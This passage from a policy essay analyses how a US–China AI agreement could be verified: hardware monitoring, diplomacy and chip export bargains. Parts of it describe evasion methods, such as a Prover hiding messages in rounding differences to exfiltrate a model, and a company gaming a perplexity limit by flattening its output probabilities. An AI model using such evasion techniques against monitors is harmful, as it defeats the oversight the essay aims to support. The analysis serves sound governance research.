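A Prover could also hide information in a model's answers. If the Verifier repeats a computation and gets a slightly different result, it cannot tell whether the difference is a rounding error or a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

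The differences arise because computers round numbers as they add them. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip handles together. Baker and colleagues had listed this difficulty in 2025 but thought it could be managed, for example by using whole-number arithmetic.

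*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that developers need not change their arithmetic. When Cankaya ran the same model with the same type of chip, software and settings, the results were identical down to the last bit. The exceptions came from a few routines, rarely used in modern software, that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Most of the settings stay fixed, so the developer would only have to keep a running record of how many requests the chip processed together.

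Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on ordinary processors, and tested it on a full pass through a small language model. A Verifier could use such a program to check some results without owning the Prover's chips. Speed is a problem, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating AI chips in software takes around 10,000 times as much computing. So far, the program reproduces only the running of a finished model, not the training of a new one.

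This program is the most complete part of the 2026 work. The isolated testing system is still a design, and basic questions remain open, such as how to install and power the equipment securely. Cankaya hopes to keep its cost below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. Cryptography might eventually replace the isolated computers by letting a Prover show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. However, in one experiment Cankaya cites, a proof for a single pass through a mid-sized language model took 803 seconds.

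### When fewer chips are enough

All the hardware methods become less useful if dangerous work needs fewer chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, work that takes 36,000 chips today would take 6,000 in a year and 1,000 in two years, even if chips did not improve. A Verifier that monitored only clusters of several thousand chips would then miss it.

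Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute were usually too high, so outsiders cannot safely judge from a model's abilities how many chips were used to train it.

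Even with these figures, a Verifier could for now still check frontier training. An NVIDIA H100 chip running at half its peak speed for low-precision arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would occupy roughly 13,000 chips for three months, well within the scale that Baker and colleagues consider. But a model that needed a tenth as much computation would occupy only 1,300 chips for the same period. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that developers will keep large clusters even if individual training runs shrink.

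Baker and colleagues accept that states probably cannot enforce a fixed limit on compute or capabilities indefinitely. They treat verification as a way to oversee the newest capabilities while governments learn to defend against them, before cheaper versions spread. If the defences are not ready by then, verification will only have delayed the danger. States could gain more time by restricting chip production or expensive experiments with algorithms, but this would have considerable downsides.

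Lowering the threshold would soon affect ordinary computer owners. A hundred high-end gaming processors have about as much computing power as 33 H100 chips, so a rule that covered tens of AI chips would have to cover equipment sold to the public. Analog sensors would probably fail first, because a smaller violation could fall within their margin of error.

### How verification could be abused

Monitoring equipment could be used for spying or sabotage, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to agree on simple, open designs and to take apart a random sample of the devices. Because a cheater could study an open design for weaknesses, they suggest publishing some details for outside experts to test and keeping others secret.

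Hardware that blocks prohibited work raises a larger danger. One version would slow a chip down unless it regularly received a new licence, so whoever issued the licences could cripple a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any slowdown. They also suggest letting the Prover issue its own licences while the Verifier watches, so that the Verifier would know which chips were running but could not switch them off.

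Verification could also expose ordinary users' sensitive information, because a Verifier checking how companies use their models may need records of what people typed, including medical details or government secrets. Companies could keep only a random sample, store it for a few days and hold it in the user's own country. Baker and colleagues would also exempt some small users, and they advise against developing better lie detectors for staff interviews because governments could misuse them.

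These guardrails work better against a hostile foreign government than against two governments that agree to misuse the system. Cankaya wants the isolated computers to run new screening programs on old records, so that a cheater cannot know what future inspectors will look for. The same ability could let governments search old conversations for political dissent. Limiting verification to large clusters would protect someone who runs a small model at home, but not the millions of people who use chatbots running on the clusters a Verifier would monitor.

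## Is verification what holds back a US–China agreement?

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military uses of AI, but the talks stalled. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. On this account, the talks failed before the two sides could have reached a dispute over inspections.

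The two governments tried again in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this announcement the turning point. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover ways to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

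Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, where the two sides agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

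Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention this agreement, though it reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

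The scope of Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans in charge is uncertain, because Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone that chose a single target by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Either version would be very hard to check, because an army could show inspectors a system that waits for human approval and later remove that step with a software update. Trump and Xi evidently didn't need verification to make this promise, but they gave up little by making it if they already intended to keep humans in charge.

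### The case that verification is missing

A rule against releasing untested models, or a limit on how fast companies develop new ones, would demand much more. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ben Harack and colleagues (2025) argue that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it. This would help explain why the announcements of 2026 contain no limits on AI development. Officials have little reason to propose a limit they think nobody can check, so inspections could matter even if there is no public quarrel over them.

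Harack and colleagues find that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. Baker and his co-authors sound less confident, and expect the hardware methods to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. The two positions are compatible. A device that copies network traffic requires no scientific breakthrough, but engineers still have to make it fast enough for a data centre and find out whether a hostile government can fool it. The difficulty of verification also depends on what the agreement covers, as it is easier to confirm that a declared data centre exists than to establish everything its chips have done.

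Many people who build frontier AI also think the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that once AI automates AI research, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

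The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later if necessary. This is close to Baker's argument that researchers should prepare before governments want an agreement. The request came from employees, not their companies, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

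This is good evidence about the pressure inside AI companies but weaker evidence about what prevents a treaty, because most signatories have no special knowledge of what Trump or Xi would accept. They also asked for "technical and governance tools", so verification can be only part of what they think is missing.

### Obstacles that inspectors cannot remove

A government might reject a limit even if it were certain that its rival would comply. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind the United States in AI models and the hardware that runs them. Their article, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, was published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation. If they are right, better inspections could assure Washington that both sides were complying, but the agreement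 would still be bad for the United States.

The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A freeze on new models would prevent the leading country from moving further ahead. It would give up much less by agreeing to test models for their usefulness to terrorists, especially if its companies already ran such tests.

Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. Expected cheating is by itself a reason to want inspections, but they consider meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. The same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email, and an inspector's inventory would not show the difference.

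They disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the article containing these two claims, using ideas from a conversation with one of them. The claims could still be right, but the article dismisses inspections without examining any particular method. The fraudulent email example is a good objection to a rule about individual uses of AI, because writing such an email takes very little computing. It is a weaker objection to Baker and colleagues' proposals, which concern thousands of chips running for months and would check the work the chips do as well as count them.

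A better objection comes from the history in the article. The other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was violating it after the First World War, but they lacked the political will to enforce it, and the treaty failed.

Baker had already included weak political will in his 2023 list of other obstacles to an AI treaty, along with international tension and commitment problems. A commitment problem arises when a state cannot make a believable promise about its future behaviour. Inspectors cannot check whether a government will still want to comply next year. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and agrees to pause while China catches up. China could comply throughout the pause and then leave the agreement once the two were level. Inspectors would notice immediately, but the United States would already have lost its lead.

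All three obstacles are visible in the diplomacy of 2026. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Bessent called American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Neither gave the difficulty of checking on China as the reason. Concerns about leadership and verification can overlap, since a president who expects China to cheat will also expect to lose the lead if he accepts limits. Even so, the more immediate obstacle appears to be that Washington does not want strict limits. If that changed, verification could quickly become the main difficulty.

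Beijing's intentions are harder to judge. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. Dodge and Hochberg interpret China's enthusiasm for regulation as a plan to bind the United States and then cheat, but a government that sincerely feared AI might say the same things. An offer to admit inspectors would be some evidence of sincerity. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because even a state with no banned programme may have other secrets to protect, as Iraq did after 1991.

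### Cooperation without inspectors

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts, with no bargaining and no binding treaty. Each side would explain how it tests models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how it reduces those dangers. Red lines might come later, once the two sides had built a minimum of trust. They suggest as a model the 2024 statement in which Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government thought this was a sensible policy for itself, so neither made its restraint conditional on the other's.

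Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another American think tank, calls his similar approach "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he argues that each country should make its own systems safer for the sake of its own security. He thinks strong, binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and treats them as a possible bonus.

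Either approach can begin without verification. An American laboratory that learns a better way to detect dangerous abilities can use it whether or not a Chinese laboratory does. Sheehan says he would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable.

Sheehan also wants the talks to show each country what the other is doing, because officials who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume the worst. He accepts that Americans cannot simply believe a Chinese official who says China is testing for some danger, but he expects a long technical discussion to reveal whether the official's colleagues have thought seriously about the danger. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials make the related argument that the talks offer Washington insight into China's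 advances and vulnerabilities.

Through discussion, each side can learn whether the other understands a test, but not whether it ran the test on its most dangerous model. That is enough if each side would run the test anyway, but not if safety requires a large sacrifice. For example, a government might accept a six-month delay to fix a dangerous model if it knew that its rival would do the same, but otherwise release the model on time. Baker's argument is strongest in cases like this. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

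### A rule must be defined before anyone can check it

People who want a stronger agreement disagree about what it should contain. MacCarthy and Schonander describe two proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the two governments to define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models. The amount of verification needed would vary greatly with the commitments chosen.

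| Possible commitment | What the other country would need to check |
|---|---|
| Exchange testing methods | Nothing before the exchange, though it may want to know later whether anyone uses them |
| Report serious AI incidents | Whether the reports are true, and whether any incidents remain secret |
| Keep humans involved in major military actions | How commanders use their systems in practice |
| Test frontier models before release | Whether the tested model is the one in use, and whether an untested one is running elsewhere |
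| Slow frontier development | What every large group of chips is doing, including any that are hidden |

Even a simple aim can be hard to turn into a rule. Suppose the two governments agree to limit how capable AI models may become, and decide to judge capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate it, a tester shows the model a passage one word at a time (in practice, often a piece of a word) and records the probability that the model gave to each correct word beforehand. If there are *N* words and the model gave the *i*-th one probability *pᵢ*, then

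perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better predictions lower the perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum for it.

Perplexity does not measure everything a model can do. Companies also train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. This can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

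A company could game the measure. Suppose its model gives each correct word a probability of 80 per cent, for a perplexity of 1.25. The company then adjusts the model so that its probabilities are closer together. The correct word now gets 50 per cent, still more than any other word, and perplexity rises to 2. The model appears much weaker, but if it always writes the most probable word, it will produce the same text as before.

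Perfect verification would not solve this problem. Inspectors could measure the right model's perplexity on a secret passage, without putting the company's data at risk, and correctly report that the model was within the limit. Baker and colleagues concede that limits on compute have a similar problem, since somebody must still decide whether a limit addresses the danger.

Governments might choose a rule partly because they can check it, as negotiators did in 1963 when they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Research on verification can therefore help negotiators decide what an agreement should say, as long as they don't choose a rule merely because it is easy to measure.

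### Could access to chips be part of a bargain?

Verification could also affect bargaining over American export controls. If the United States could check how buyers used its chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest, it might sell more of them for harmless work and refuse to sell to anyone who rejected monitoring.

The bargain Baker and colleagues describe would require buyers to show how they used particular chips, so the sale would not depend on whether Beijing had become sincere about safety. Many American experts oppose a different bargain. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials are interested only in trading safety measures for looser controls, because a half-hearted concession would not make AI safe. MacCarthy and Schonander also reject giving China more powerful chips in return for restrictions on its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

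Inspecting imported American chips would still not satisfy people who want to limit China's total computing power. A Chinese company might have 10,000 Chinese-made chips and use half for hospitals and half for weapons research. It could import enough American chips to take over the hospital work, then move all 10,000 Chinese chips to weapons research. American inspectors would find every imported chip being used as the buyer had promised. To prevent this, they would have to monitor China's own chips too, which Beijing would probably resist much more strongly.

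Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China as much of the technology as possible, including chips, remote access to them and "the chips already in the wild". But this policy also requires knowing where chips are and who is using them. Dodge and Hochberg say the existing controls work poorly, citing three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips. Better ways of tracking chips could therefore help American officials even without a treaty with China.

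In November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. The best chip China could buy with a licence was NVIDIA's second-tier H200, and Bessent said there had been few orders because China was trying to build its own supply, AsiaOne reported. Buyers reluctant to depend on American chips are unlikely to prefer ones with American monitoring. Bessent also thought China was "probably many years behind". If so, the most advanced American chips would remain a valuable incentive for some time, but they will lose that value as Chinese chips improve. An offer of monitored sales would therefore probably achieve more now than after years of further research.
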